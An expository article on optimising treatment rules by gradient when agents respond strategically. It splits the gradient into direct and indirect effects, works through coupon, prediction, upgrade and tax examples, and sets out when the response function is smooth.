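# Optimising a policy by gradient when agents respond strategically, and when the optimum is unique

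## What does the planner choose, and how do agents respond?

Firms, governments and online platforms often use rules that turn data about a person into a decision about them, such as whether they get a discount, what interest they pay on a loan or whether they can enter a programme. Economists call the decision a treatment, the people subject to it agents, and whoever sets the rule the planner. The rule usually contains a few adjustable numbers, such as the weight a credit score puts on past repayments, and the planner wants the values that give the best average result. One way to look for them is to work out how a slight change in each number affects the average result, and then move the numbers in the direction that improves it.

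The data come from people who care about the decision and may change their behaviour to influence it. In spring 2016 the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba ran an experiment on more than 100 million customers, offering special prices to a random set of those who had left a product in their shopping cart for over 24 hours. Sales of the promoted products doubled at first, according to *Olin study* (2019), an account of the research by WashU's Olin business school. Then customers caught on and began keeping things in the cart for longer to get a discount, so an abandoned cart was no longer a clear sign of hesitation.

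*Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2022) gives a general model of this problem. In the February 2021 version, the treatment can be any number, such as a price or a prediction, and Munro improves the rule by gradient steps. In the March 2022 version, the treatment is binary (an agent gets it or doesn't) and a global search replaces the gradient. The notation below follows the February 2021 version.

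### The order of play

1. The planner announces the policy parameters β, the numbers that fix how treatment depends on what an agent reports.
2. Each agent has a type θ, which covers everything unobserved that shapes the agent's behaviour and results. The agent sees β and makes a report X = x(β, θ). The function x is the response function.
3. The agent receives the treatment W = w(X; β).
4. The outcome Y = y(W, θ) follows, and the planner gets a payoff π(W, Y) from this agent.

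The planner's objective Π(β) is the average of π(W, Y) over all types in the population. Written out in full:

Π(β) = E[ π( w(x(β, θ); β), y(w(x(β, θ); β), θ) ) ]

The planner knows w and π, having chosen both. The functions x and y are unknown. (Later versions of the paper use the letter π for the treatment rule itself, which is worth knowing before comparing formulas.)

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The order matters. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong et al., 2017) points out that the right notion of equilibrium depends on who learns what and when. A planner who commits first should judge each β by the reports it would bring about, not by the reports already collected.

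An agent usually chooses what to report by weighing the benefit of treatment against the burden of changing the report. The agent and the planner may value different things. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) explicitly separates the private benefit of treatment, which drives behaviour, from the effect of treatment on outcomes, which drives welfare. A person whom the treatment would harm may therefore still work to get it.

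The four steps don't require agents to respond well. Most of the literature on strategic responses assumes that agents know the published rule exactly, but *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) instead has them estimate it from data. Munro's response function can allow for some imperfect knowledge of the rule. It covers agents who misperceive the rule, as well as those who dislike risk or don't respond at all, all of whom Munro lists in the 2023 version of the paper, *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*.

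The model assumes that the report affects the outcome only through the treatment, so an agent who improves a report does not become a better candidate. Bong's example is a borrower who becomes an authorised user on someone else's well-established credit card, which improves the credit record but leaves the borrower's finances unchanged. The assumption fails for someone who studies for an entrance test and learns the subject. The model also assumes that each agent responds only to the rule, not to other agents, which would be wrong if they were competing for a fixed number of places. In Munro's set-up, a new batch of agents arrives each time the planner changes the rule, so agents have no reason to consider future rules when they choose their reports.

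### What a gradient is for

Π gives one number for every setting of β. Its gradient at a given β, written ∇Π(β), is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast Π rises when that parameter goes up a little and the others stay put. Together the slopes give the direction in which Π rises fastest. Gradient ascent starts from some β, computes the gradient there, moves β a short way along it, and repeats:

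new β = old β + η ∇Π(old β)

where η is the step size. Take a single parameter and the objective Π(β) = −(β − 3)². At β = 1 the slope is 4, so with η = 0.25 the next value is 2. The slope there is 2 and the next value is 2.5, then 2.75, and so on towards 3, where the slope is zero and the procedure stops. On this objective the stopping point is the best one. On a bumpier objective it could be a minor peak, and strong concavity is the condition that rules this out.

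The parameters appear in Π through both the rule w and the response function x, so the gradient splits into a direct effect, with reports held fixed, and an indirect effect through changed reports.

### The classical problem, where reports are fixed

Take away step 2 and the problem becomes much easier. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, studied a utilitarian planner who sees people's characteristics and chooses treatments to maximise average welfare. Suppose the treatment is binary and the characteristics x sort people into groups. Let f(x) be the share of people in group x, δ(x) the probability with which the planner treats them, and τ(x) the group's average treatment effect, meaning the average difference between a member's outcome with treatment and without it. The average outcome in the whole population is then

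(average outcome if nobody gets treatment) + Σ f(x) τ(x) δ(x)

with the sum running over groups. This is linear in the treatment probabilities. Raising δ(x) by one percentage point always adds the same amount, whatever δ(x) already is and whatever happens in the other groups. So the planner can settle each group separately: treat everyone in it if τ(x) is positive and no one if it is negative. Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 gain nothing.

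Estimation is also easy in principle. The planner randomises the treatment once, compares the average outcomes of treated and untreated people within each group, and treats the groups where the difference is positive. Manski's paper is mostly about the harder question of how finely to divide people into groups when the sample is small.

With step 2 restored, both f and τ depend on the rule. The conditional average treatment effect is now the average effect among agents who make a given report *under a given rule*, because different agents would make that report under a different rule. Raising the treatment probability for one report can change who makes every other report, so the objective is no longer linear and the planner can no longer choose each group's treatment probability separately.

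The effect of manipulation on the planner depends on who manipulates. Bong gives an exact expression for a yes-or-no eligibility rule. If treatment is worth 1 to each person, people whom the rule would exclude on their original characteristics still get in when their cheapest way of qualifying costs at most 1. Manipulation changes the rule's value by the sum of these entrants' treatment effects, averaged over the population. It helps the planner if most of the entrants benefit from treatment, and the loss comes from entrants whom the treatment harms.

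The outcome also depends on whether agents face the same costs of manipulation. In a version of Bong's model with linear treatment effects and quadratic manipulation costs, if everyone's costs are equal, the planner raises the cutoff by exactly the amount by which people can inflate their apparent treatment effect, and the same people get treatment as in the ideal allocation. If costs differ, a single cutoff cannot achieve this. Suppose one group can raise its apparent effect by 0.90 and another by only 0.35. A cutoff of 0.90 keeps out everyone whom the treatment would harm, but it also excludes members of the second group whose true effect is between 0 and 0.55.

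### Assigning a treatment is not predicting an outcome

A planner needs to know how its decision changes each person's outcome, so a good prediction of the outcome is not enough. If a shop gives coupons to the people most likely to buy after receiving one, many will go to people who would have bought at full price. The shop cannot directly observe a coupon's effect on a customer, because no one can observe the same customer both with and without it.

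*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compares rules for choosing which students to remind to renew their financial aid applications, using an experiment with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. In 2017, text and email reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. Targeting the students least likely to file on their own did very badly, because the reminders worked better on students with a middling or high chance of filing, who needed only a push. The paper's preferred rule achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone by reminding half the students.

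Predicted outcomes can still be useful for targeting. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) that ranking people by predicted outcome can work well when treatment effects are small and outcomes carry information about them, since outcomes are easier to estimate. Similarly, Athey and colleagues found that their simple model built on predicted filing rates beat a fully flexible estimate of treatment effects. I think the two papers are compatible, because the treatment effect is the right criterion and a predicted outcome is sometimes a less noisy guide to it than a direct estimate.

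Prediction is a special case of the general model. Here the treatment W is the prediction, the payoff is the negative squared error, −(Y − W)², and the outcome Y depends only on the type, so y(W, θ) = y(θ). Maximising Π then means minimising the average squared error.

Strategic behaviour entered machine learning through this special case. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household correlates with children's success at school. A school could use this number to select pupils, but only until parents found out and bought cheap books. The paper models the problem as a game between Jury, who publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects, and Contestant, who may then alter the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so when an input would be rejected, Contestant alters it only if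 the cost is below 2. Jury wants the decision to be correct for the *original* input. Hardt and colleagues show that Jury's problem has efficient near-optimal solutions for some natural kinds of cost, but that for general costs even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They credit Brückner and Scheffer with an earlier Stackelberg model of learning against an adversary.

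Performative prediction, the study of predictors whose deployment changes the data they predict, is broader than strategic classification. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as one instance of it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) let the whole distribution of the data depend on the deployed model without specifying the mechanism. Munro's model specifies the mechanism as a response function and adds treatments that change outcomes.

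### Two running examples

| | COUPON | PREDICTION |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy parameters β | a, the probability of a coupon for an item left in the cart | β₀ and β₁ |
| Type θ | kind of buyer, cost of imitation | Z, R and γ |
| Report X | leave the item in the cart, or buy at once | Z + γβ₁ |
| Treatment W | coupon or no coupon | the prediction β₀ + β₁X |
| Outcome Y | profit from the customer | Z + R |
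| Objective Π | average profit | minus the average squared error |

COUPON comes from Munro's 2023 version. A firm earns $10 on each sale at full price and $5 with a coupon. Half the customers are always-buyers, who buy either way, so giving one of them a coupon costs the firm $5. The other half are reluctant buyers, who never buy at full price and buy 75% of the time with a coupon, so giving one of them a coupon earns the firm $3.75 on average. The firm cannot see which kind a customer is, only whether they leave the item in the cart. Reluctant buyers always leave it there, while always-buyers never do when they have no incentive to.

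If reports were fixed, the classical rule would give a coupon for every item left in a cart, and the average profit would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.75 = $6.875 per customer. But an always-buyer gains $5 from a coupon and can imitate a reluctant buyer at a cost C, which is distributed uniformly across customers between $0 and $10. If an item left in the cart earns a coupon with probability a, and buying at once earns none, an always-buyer imitates when C is at most 5a. The share of always-buyers who imitate is therefore a/2, which rises from zero at a = 0 to half at a = 1.

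PREDICTION is a simulation from the February 2021 version. A platform predicts the quality Y of a piece of content from its click-through rate X, and the producer of the content wants the prediction to be high. Z is the click-through rate without manipulation, and quality is Y = Z + R, where R is a part of quality that clicks do not reveal. Both are standard normal. The producer chooses X to maximise

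β₀ + β₁X − (X − Z)² / (2γ)

The last term is the cost of manipulation, and γ measures the producer's ability to manipulate. One more unit of X adds β₁ to the prediction and (X − Z)/γ to the cost. The producer chooses X to make these equal, which gives the response function X = Z + γβ₁. Every producer therefore inflates clicks more when the platform puts more weight on them.

Manipulation is harmful here because producers differ in their ability γ, which is uniform between 0 and 1.5. If all producers had the same γ, every report would be too high by the same amount, and the platform could cancel the inflation by lowering β₀, much as Bong's planner raises the cutoff when costs are equal. Because γ varies, a high click-through rate can come from good content or from skilled manipulation, and the platform cannot separate the two by changing β₀.

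## How does the gradient split into direct and indirect effects?

The chain rule of calculus separates the direct effect of a change in the rule from its indirect effect through reports.

### Following one agent

Take an agent of type θ and raise one policy parameter β slightly. The agent's treatment is w(x(β, θ); β), so β enters it twice, and the treatment changes at the rate

∂w/∂β + (∂x/∂β)(∂w/∂x)

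Here ∂w/∂β is the change in treatment for an agent whose report stays the same. The product is the change in the agent's report multiplied by the effect of the report on the treatment.

The planner cares about a change in treatment because the treatment itself may cost or earn something, and because it may change the outcome. Adding these together gives the marginal value of treatment, which is what the planner gains by giving this agent one more unit of it:

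m = ∂π/∂w + (∂π/∂y)(∂y/∂w)

Multiplying m by the change in treatment, and averaging over all types, gives the gradient in the February 2021 version of Munro's paper:

∇Π(β) = E[ m · ∂w/∂β ] + E[ m · (∂x/∂β)(∂w/∂x) ]

The average containing ∂w/∂β is the direct effect and the one containing ∂x/∂β is the indirect effect. (The formula assumes that all these derivatives exist, which is not automatic.)

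| Factor | Meaning | Does the planner know it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∂π/∂w | change in the payoff per unit of treatment, with the outcome held fixed | yes |
| ∂π/∂y | value to the planner of one more unit of the outcome | yes |
| ∂y/∂w | effect of the treatment on the outcome | no, but randomising the treatment can reveal it |
| ∂w/∂β | change in treatment for an unchanged report | yes |
| ∂w/∂x | change in treatment per unit of the report | yes |
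| ∂x/∂β | change in the report when the rule changes | no, and randomising the treatment does not reveal it |

The treatment effect ∂y/∂w is the only part of the direct effect that the planner doesn't already know. The usual practice is to estimate it, set ∂x/∂β to zero, and look for the β at which the direct effect is zero.

In one of Munro's simulations, a seller charges each customer a personal price W = p₀ + p₁X, where X is reported by the customer. A customer who values the product at V buys Y = V − W units, and the payoff is the revenue WY. Then ∂π/∂w = Y, ∂π/∂y = W and ∂y/∂w = −1, so m = Y − W. A customer with V = 16 who faces a price of 6 buys 10 units, so m = 4, and a price rise of 0.10 should raise revenue by about 0.40 (the exact figure is 0.39). Customers respond to a larger p₁ by reporting a lower X, which lowers their price. This reduces revenue when m is positive, but increases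 it when the price is so high that m is negative.

### The split in the prediction example

In PREDICTION the payoff is −(Y − W)² and the prediction doesn't change Y, so m = 2(Y − W), which is positive when the prediction is too low. With W = β₀ + β₁X and X = Z + γβ₁, the derivatives for the parameter β₁ are ∂w/∂β₁ = X, ∂w/∂x = β₁ and ∂x/∂β₁ = γ, and therefore

direct effect = E[ 2(Y − W) X ]

indirect effect = E[ 2(Y − W) γβ₁ ]

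Suppose the platform has set β₀ so that its predictions are right on average, and γ is uniform between 0 and 1.5. The direct effect is then 2(1 − β₁) − 0.375β₁³ and the indirect effect is −0.375β₁³. Without manipulation, the best weight would be β₁ = 1. At that weight each effect is −0.375, so each is a reason to lower the weight, and a planner who left out the indirect effect would get only half of the slope. The two effects sum to zero at a weight of about 0.80.

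The direct effect at β₁ = 1 is not zero because it holds reports fixed at their current values, which already include manipulation. The indirect effect comes from the further manipulation that a slightly higher weight would cause. It is negative because the producers who are best at manipulating, whose quality the platform already overestimates, would raise their reports the most.

The indirect effect can be left out when the average of the product of m, ∂x/∂β and ∂w/∂x is zero. Munro writes that treating reports as fixed misses the best rule unless the average of (∂x/∂β)(∂w/∂x) is zero, but this condition omits m. If every producer had the same γ, for example, Munro's average would be γβ₁, which is not zero. But m averages zero once β₀ is right, and multiplying it by the same number for everyone still gives an average of zero, so the indirect effect vanishes. The best rule is then β₁ = 1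 and β₀ = −γ, and an ordinary regression of quality on the reports made under that rule returns those values.

### Counting agents at each report

The same gradient has a version that does not follow individual agents at all. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, write it for performative prediction. A model with parameters β produces data z with density p_β(z), which gives the relative frequency of each possible data point. The model's loss on a data point is ℓ(z; β), and the aim is to make the average loss small. Its gradient is

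E[ ∇ℓ(z; β) ] + E[ ℓ(z; β) ∇log p_β(z) ]

The average of ∇ℓ measures how the loss on existing data changes with the model when the data distribution is held fixed. The other average weights the loss at each z by ∇log p_β(z), the proportional rate at which data points like z become more or less common as β changes. If points with a high loss are becoming more common, this part is positive, which is bad for a planner who wants a low loss. Reversing both signs gives the gradient of an objective to be maximised.

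The formula follows from the product rule. The average loss is the integral of ℓ(z; β) p_β(z), and β appears in both factors. Differentiating ℓ gives the fixed-data part. Differentiating p_β gives the integral of ℓ ∇p_β, and since ∇p_β = p_β ∇log p_β, this integral is the average of ℓ ∇log p_β over the current data. Miller and colleagues point out that the planner usually can't compute this average because it depends on an unknown density.

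Weighting the loss by changes in frequency gives the same answer as following each agent's report. Suppose ten people move from a report where the loss is 3 to a report where the loss is 5. If we follow the people, each adds 2 to the total loss, so it rises by 20. If we instead count the people at each report, ten more at a loss of 5 add 50 and ten fewer at a loss of 3 remove 30, so the total again rises by 20. For reports that vary continuously, integration by parts does the same conversion, turning the average of ℓ times ∇log p_β into the average of the slope of ℓ times the speed at which each data point moves.

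We can check this with an example from Miller and colleagues. The data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean εβ, so ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model parameter β. The loss is ½(z − β)². Write each data point as z = εβ + u, where u is noise that does not depend on β. With u held fixed, the loss changes with β at the rate (z − β)(ε − 1), which is the sum of a direct part −(z − β) and an indirect part ε(z − β). The average of z − β is (ε − 1)β, so the indirect part averages ε(ε − 1)β.

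In the density version, ∇log p_β(z) is ε(z − εβ), which equals εu. The indirect part is the average of ½((ε − 1)β + u)² · εu. Expanding the product gives terms in u, u² and u³. Because u and u³ average zero and u² averages 1, the result is ε(ε − 1)β, as before.

The two splits differ when the treatment changes outcomes. Miller and colleagues describe an election forecast in which the polling data stay the same but a prediction of a large margin discourages people from voting. Because z includes the outcome, their formula counts this response in the term with the changing density. Munro's split includes an effect of the treatment on the outcome in m, and so in the direct effect, as long as nobody's report changes. The two splits agree in a treatment problem only if z is the pair of report and type, rather than report and outcome.

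The density version also covers discrete reports, which the version for individual agents does not. In COUPON, customers either leave an item in the cart or buy at once. A slightly higher coupon probability flips a few customers' reports and leaves the rest unchanged, so ∂x/∂β is zero for almost every customer, and the individual version would wrongly give an indirect effect of zero. The density version instead uses the share of customers who leave an item in the cart, which changes smoothly with the coupon probability.

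### When there are only a few possible reports

The later versions of Munro's paper, which use a binary treatment, build on this. The policy parameters are the treatment probabilities δ(x), one for each possible report x. The planner's objective, apart from a constant, is the average of δ(X)τ, where τ is an agent's own treatment effect.

In the 2023 version, Munro shows that the slope of the objective with respect to δ(x) is

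f(x)τ(x) + s(x)

where f(x) and τ(x) are the group shares and average treatment effects of the classical problem, now measured under the current rule. The product f(x)τ(x), which is the whole slope when reports are fixed, is the direct effect. The indirect effect is

s(x) = Σ [δ(x′) − δ(x)] · E[ τ · ∂Pr(X = x′ | τ)/∂δ(x) ]

with the sum running over all the other reports x′.

Raising δ(x) draws some agents from reporting x′ to reporting x, so the probability of reporting x′ falls and the derivative is negative. Each of these agents used to get the treatment with probability δ(x′) and now gets it with probability δ(x). The value of each switch to the planner is this change in probability times the agent's treatment effect τ, and s(x) sums these values over all the switchers.

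So if x has a higher treatment probability than the reports the switchers come from, s(x) is positive when treatment benefits the switchers on average and negative when it harms them. The sign doesn't depend on the average effect among everyone who already reports x. The March 2022 version calls the switchers' average effect a local average treatment effect, the econometric term for the average effect among people whose behaviour a small change in policy would alter.

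The slope also gives a test that any best rule must pass:

- If δ(x) = 1, the slope must be zero or positive, since otherwise the planner would gain by lowering δ(x).
- If δ(x) = 0, the slope must be zero or negative.
- If δ(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, the slope must be exactly zero.

When reports are fixed, s(x) is zero and the test reduces to the classical rule. Strategic reports can make s(x) negative and larger in magnitude than f(x)τ(x). The planner then does better by treating fewer of the people who report x, even though they benefit from treatment on average.

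### Why a 75% chance of a coupon beats a certain one

Suppose the firm in COUPON gives coupons only for items left in the cart, with probability a. The people who leave items there are the reluctant buyers, who are half of all customers and worth $3.75 per coupon, and the imitating always-buyers, who are a/4 of all customers and cost $5 per coupon. So

direct effect = 0.5 × 3.75 − (a/4) × 5 = 1.875 − 1.25a

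For the indirect effect, a small rise in a brings in new imitators at a rate of one quarter of all customers per unit of a. Each goes from no chance of a coupon to a chance of a, and each coupon they receive costs the firm $5:

indirect effect = 0.25 × a × (−5) = −1.25a

The total slope is 1.875 − 2.5a, which is zero at a = 0.75. Average profit is then $5.703 per customer, compared with $5.625 when every item left in a cart earns a coupon and $5 with no coupons.

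A firm that looked only at the direct effect would raise a past 0.75. The direct effect is still 0.625 at a = 1, because most people with items in their carts are still reluctant buyers. Under the best rule, the firm refuses coupons to a quarter of this group, even though giving a coupon to someone in it raises profit by $1.36 on average.

Lowering a from 1 to 0.75 loses about $0.47 per customer in sales to reluctant buyers, but it cuts the cost of coupons for always-buyers from $1.25 to about $0.70, for a net gain of about $0.08. The coupon cost falls partly because each imitator gets a coupon less often and partly because imitators fall from 25% to 19% of all customers. Some imitators decide that a 75% chance of a coupon isn't worth the cost of imitating, while reluctant buyers don't change their behaviour when the coupon becomes uncertain.

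The firm could also discourage imitation by giving people who buy at once a coupon with probability b. At a = 0.75 and b = 0, raising b has a positive indirect effect of about 0.94, because it makes imitation less attractive. But everyone who buys at once is an always-buyer, and the direct effect of giving them coupons is about −1.56, so b stays at zero.

Randomising is useful here partly because the planner in Munro's model can change only the probability of treatment. The planner can't charge a fee for the coupon or offer a smaller one.

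Treating only some of the people who report A is also best only if treating switchers does enough harm. Munro varies this harm in an example with three equally large groups. Treatment has an effect of 4 on people who always report A and −5 on people who always report B. It has an effect of M on the third group, who can switch from B to A at a cost distributed uniformly between 0 and 2. If treatment is worth 1 to each person in the third group, the slope for report A is (4 + Ma)/3, where a is the treatment probability for A and B gets no treatment. Full treatment of A is therefore best as long as M is above −4, even when treatment harms the switchers. Below that, the best probability is 4/|M|, so it is 0.5 when M = −8.

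The same thing happens when reports vary continuously. In another version of the coupon model, Munro lets customers report any number and restricts the rule to a smooth S-shaped curve of coupon probabilities. Without manipulation, the best curve is almost a sudden jump from 0 to 1, and it earns $5.72 per customer. When customers manipulate, that curve earns only $5.49, because always-buyers just below the jump raise their reports to get over it. The best curve for customers who manipulate rises more gradually and earns $5.55, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Munro sees a parallel with work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik on prediction, where the best linear rule puts less weight on data that people can manipulate. The lower weight in PREDICTION, 0.80 instead of 1, is an example.

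A planner who wants protection against the worst case might not randomise. Munro considers the rule with the best worst-case result across all reporting patterns that any rule could cause. If manipulation changes the size of each group's average treatment effect but never its sign, this rule treats every group whose effect is positive with probability one. In COUPON it earns $5.625. The worst-case calculation uses the same set of possible reports for every rule, so it leaves out the reduction in imitation that a lower coupon probability brings.

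Munro suggests that Alibaba might have earned more by offering its promotion to 80% of the customers who left items in their carts rather than all of them. This is plausible under the coupon model, but the 80% is an illustration, not an estimate from Alibaba's data. In the model, the gain from offering the coupon with the best probability is only 1.4% of profit.

### When switching helps the planner

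In Munro's other example with two reports, a firm decides which customers to offer a product upgrade. Half are basic users and half are advanced. The firm earns $5 from each customer who gets no offer. An offer annoys basic users, who then use the product less, and profit from each falls to $1. Advanced users who get an offer buy the upgrade, and profit from each rises to $10. The firm can't see who is advanced, but it can see who has completed a certification course.

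Basic users never take the course. Advanced users value an offer at $5. Half of them would take the course even without an offer, and three quarters take it if everyone who completes it gets one.

| | COUPON | Product upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who switches as a rises | always-buyers | advanced users |
| Effect of treating one of them | −$5 | +$5 |
| Direct effect | 1.875 − 1.25a | 1.25 + 0.625a |
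| Indirect effect | −1.25a | +0.625a |
| Best a | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average profit at the best a | $5.703 | $6.875 |

Let a be the probability that someone who has completed the course gets an offer. People who haven't completed it get none. The direct and indirect effects are both positive at every a, so the firm should make the offer to everyone with a certificate. The people who change their behaviour are exactly the people the firm wants to reach, and a stronger incentive makes the certificate better at separating advanced users from basic ones.

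A planner who knows the switchers' treatment effects can therefore learn something about the best rule without knowing exactly how many people will switch. If the people who switch into the treated group benefit from treatment, the planner has no reason to treat that group with probability less than one. If treatment harms them, randomising may be better, depending on the numbers.

### When the planner can ignore the response

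The indirect effect is zero if reports don't move, since ∂x/∂β is then zero. This is the classical problem.

The indirect effect is also zero if the treatment does not depend on the report, even when agents would readily respond to a rule that did. In PREDICTION, ∂w/∂x is β₁, so the indirect effect vanishes at β₁ = 0. In the formula for s(x), the differences δ(x′) − δ(x) are all zero when every report has the same treatment probability, because agents who switch reports have the same chance of treatment as before. For a planner who starts from a uniform rule, the gradient is therefore the classical one, and the first small step towards targeting causes no loss through manipulation. In COUPON, the indirect effect is −1.25a, which is zero at a = 0 and grows in magnitude as the rule relies more on the report.

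The response also drops out if the planner's objective is the agents' own utility, by a result that economists call the envelope theorem. Suppose an agent chooses the report x to maximise a utility U(x, β, θ). If the planner wants to maximise the average of the same U, the gradient for one agent is

∂U/∂β + (∂x/∂β)(∂U/∂x)

∂U/∂x is zero at the agent's best report, because otherwise a slightly different report would be better. The product containing it is also zero, so the planner can treat reports as fixed when calculating the gradient.

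The producers in PREDICTION get a utility of β₀ + β₁X − (X − Z)²/(2γ). At their best report, X = Z + γβ₁, this equals β₀ + β₁Z + γβ₁²/2, whose derivative with respect to β₁ is Z + γβ₁, or X. Differentiating the original expression with respect to β₁ while holding X fixed also gives X. A platform that cared only about producers' utility could therefore ignore manipulation when computing the gradient, but a platform that wants accurate predictions has to account for it.

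The same result holds for a different reason when reports flip from one value to another. An always-buyer who is just about to imitate is indifferent, because the cost of imitating equals the coupon's expected value, 5a. The switch therefore changes the firm's profit but not that customer's welfare.

The theorem applies only if the planner counts the agents' costs of changing their reports. Agreeing with the agents on who should be treated isn't enough. In the upgrade example, the firm and the advanced users both want advanced users to get the offer, and each side gains $5 from it, but the indirect effect is 0.625a rather than zero. This is because the firm benefits when another advanced user takes the course but doesn't count the user's time as a cost. If it did, the marginal user's cost of 5a would cancel the firm's expected gain of 5a, and the effect of switching would be zero.

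### The same split in tax theory

Public economists have long used a similar decomposition. Emmanuel Saez's *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates* (2001) derives the best tax rates from the effects of a small rate increase. The mechanical effect is the extra revenue the government would collect if nobody changed their behaviour. The behavioural effect is the revenue it loses because people earn or declare less.

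A flat income tax fits Munro's formula directly. The policy parameter is the tax rate t, the report X is declared income, the treatment is the tax bill tX, and a government that only wants revenue has m = 1. Then ∂w/∂β = X and ∂w/∂x = t, and the gradient for one taxpayer is

X + t · ∂X/∂t

Tax revenue is tX, where t is the tax rate and X is declared income. Its derivative with respect to t is the sum of a mechanical effect, X, and a behavioural effect, t · ∂X/∂t. Let e be the elasticity of declared income, the percentage by which it rises when the share of income that people keep, 1 − t, rises by one per cent. The behavioural effect is then −eXt/(1 − t). If e is constant, revenue is highest at t = 1/(1 + e), which is 80% when e is 0.25.

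Saez's government also cares about taxpayers. A small tax rise costs a taxpayer the mechanical amount X. By the envelope theorem, the taxpayer's adjustment of income adds nothing to that loss, because the taxpayer had already chosen the best income. If the government values a dollar in the taxpayer's hands at g dollars of revenue, the mechanical effect shrinks to (1 − g)X while the behavioural effect stays the same. The best rate then satisfies t/(1 − t) = (1 − g)/e. With g = 0.5 and the same elasticity, the best rate falls from 80% to about 67%.

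Raj Chetty's *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* (2009) explains that an economist can often judge a small change in policy from a few measurable responses, without a complete model of people's preferences and costs. Different models that imply the same responses give the same answer. Munro's gradient has this property too. In COUPON, the firm needs to know how many customers start imitating when a rises and how a coupon changes the profit from them, but not whether they imitate because they are patient or because they love a bargain.

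But a planner who assigns treatments usually needs to know more than a tax authority does. When a taxpayer declares a dollar less, the government loses t dollars, whoever the taxpayer is, so one elasticity of total income describes the behavioural effect of a flat tax. When an agent switches reports, the planner's gain or loss depends on that agent's treatment effect, which nobody can observe directly. The same increase in the number of items left in carts could hurt one firm and help another, depending on which customers started leaving them.

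Both approaches measure responses only under the current policy. The elasticity at a tax rate of 30% may differ from the elasticity at 70%, and customers who ignore a 10% chance of a coupon may respond strongly to a 90% chance. The planner therefore has to measure the gradient again after each policy change.

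## When does the gradient exist?

The formulas above use derivatives, which exist only if the functions are smooth enough. To ensure this, Munro assumes in the February 2021 version of the paper that the treatment rule w, the response function x, the outcome function y and the payoff π are all continuously differentiable, and that types have a continuous distribution (Assumption 1). Lemma 1 then gives the gradient of Π as the average of the agents' individual slopes, which is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

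Lemma 1 also needs a condition that Assumption 1 leaves out. The gradient of Π is the derivative of an average, but the formula takes the derivative first and then averages. The dominated convergence theorem allows this change of order if, at every β near the point in question, the absolute value of each agent's slope is at most some function of the type alone that has a finite average.

Without the bound, the gradient may not exist. Suppose θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and an agent of type θ contributes β²/(β² + θ²) to the objective. Each contribution is a smooth function of β with a slope of zero at β = 0, so the average slope there is zero. But the average contribution is |β| arctan(1/|β|), which is close to 1.57|β| near zero, so it has a kink at β = 0 and no derivative there. The agents with θ near zero cause the kink, because their contribution climbs from 0 to almost 1 over a tiny range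 of β. The steepest slope for type θ is about 0.65/θ, and the average of this over all types is infinite.

The bound holds in PREDICTION because each producer's slope is a quadratic expression in normal variables and has a finite average. It also holds whenever types and policy parameters lie in closed, bounded sets on which the derivatives are continuous. Munro's 2023 version explicitly uses the dominated convergence theorem when extending the results to continuous reports.

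### Where a smooth response comes from

The planner chooses w and π and can make both smooth. The response function x comes from the agents, so whether it is smooth depends on the problem they solve.

Suppose an agent picks the report X that maximises a utility U(X, β, θ). If the best report is not at the edge of the allowed range, ∂U/∂X is zero there. This has to remain true as β changes, so the derivative of ∂U/∂X along the agent's response must also be zero:

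(∂²U/∂X²)(∂x/∂β) + ∂²U/∂X∂β = 0

Solving for the response gives

∂x/∂β = −(∂²U/∂X∂β) / (∂²U/∂X²)

The implicit function theorem justifies this step if U is twice continuously differentiable and ∂²U/∂X² is nonzero at the best report. In PREDICTION, ∂²U/∂X∂β₁ is 1 and ∂²U/∂X² is −1/γ, so the slope of the response is γ, as before.

The theorem describes how one peak of the utility moves. If U is strictly concave in X, it has only one peak, so the best report moves smoothly with β. If U has two peaks, the agent chooses the higher one, and a slight change in β can make the other peak higher. The report then jumps, even though both peaks move smoothly.

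A limit on reports causes a milder problem. A student who already has full marks can't respond to a stronger incentive, so the response has a kink where the limit starts to bind. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) rules this out by assuming that every best report lies strictly inside the allowed range. It cites an argument by Frankel and Kartik that a planner can often widen the range, for example by making an exam harder.

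### A cutoff with noisy reports

Cutoff rules can easily give an agent's utility two peaks. Suppose everyone whose report exceeds a cutoff s gets a treatment worth 1, and raising a report from its original value Z to x costs (k/2)(x − Z)², where k is the curvature of the cost. An agent with full control over the report either raises it just enough to pass or leaves it at Z. In a numerical example from Sahoo and Wager, Z is 3 and k is 0.2. Passing is worth the cost as long as 0.1(s − 3)² is at most 1, so the agent's report rises with the cutoff from 3 to about 6.16. Beyond that cutoff, the report drops back to 3.

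Noise can remove the jump. A student chooses how much to study but can't choose the exact mark, so Sahoo and Wager let the final report be x + ε, where ε is normal with variance σ². The agent knows about the noise and chooses x to maximise

Φ((x − s)/σ) − (k/2)(x − Z)²

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the first term is the probability of passing. The second derivative of this utility is the slope of a normal density minus k. The slope of a normal density with variance σ² never exceeds 1/(σ²√(2πe)), or about 0.242/σ². The utility is therefore strictly concave if

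σ² > 0.242/k

Sahoo and Wager prove a more general version for reports with several components and for any smooth cost whose curvature is at least k. The best report is then unique and continuously differentiable in the rule whenever it lies inside the allowed range.

In the example with k = 0.2, the noise variance must exceed 1.21 (a standard deviation of about 1.1). Less noise moves the jump but doesn't remove it. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent gives up when the cutoff passes about 5.41, and the intended report drops from 5.82 to 3.00.

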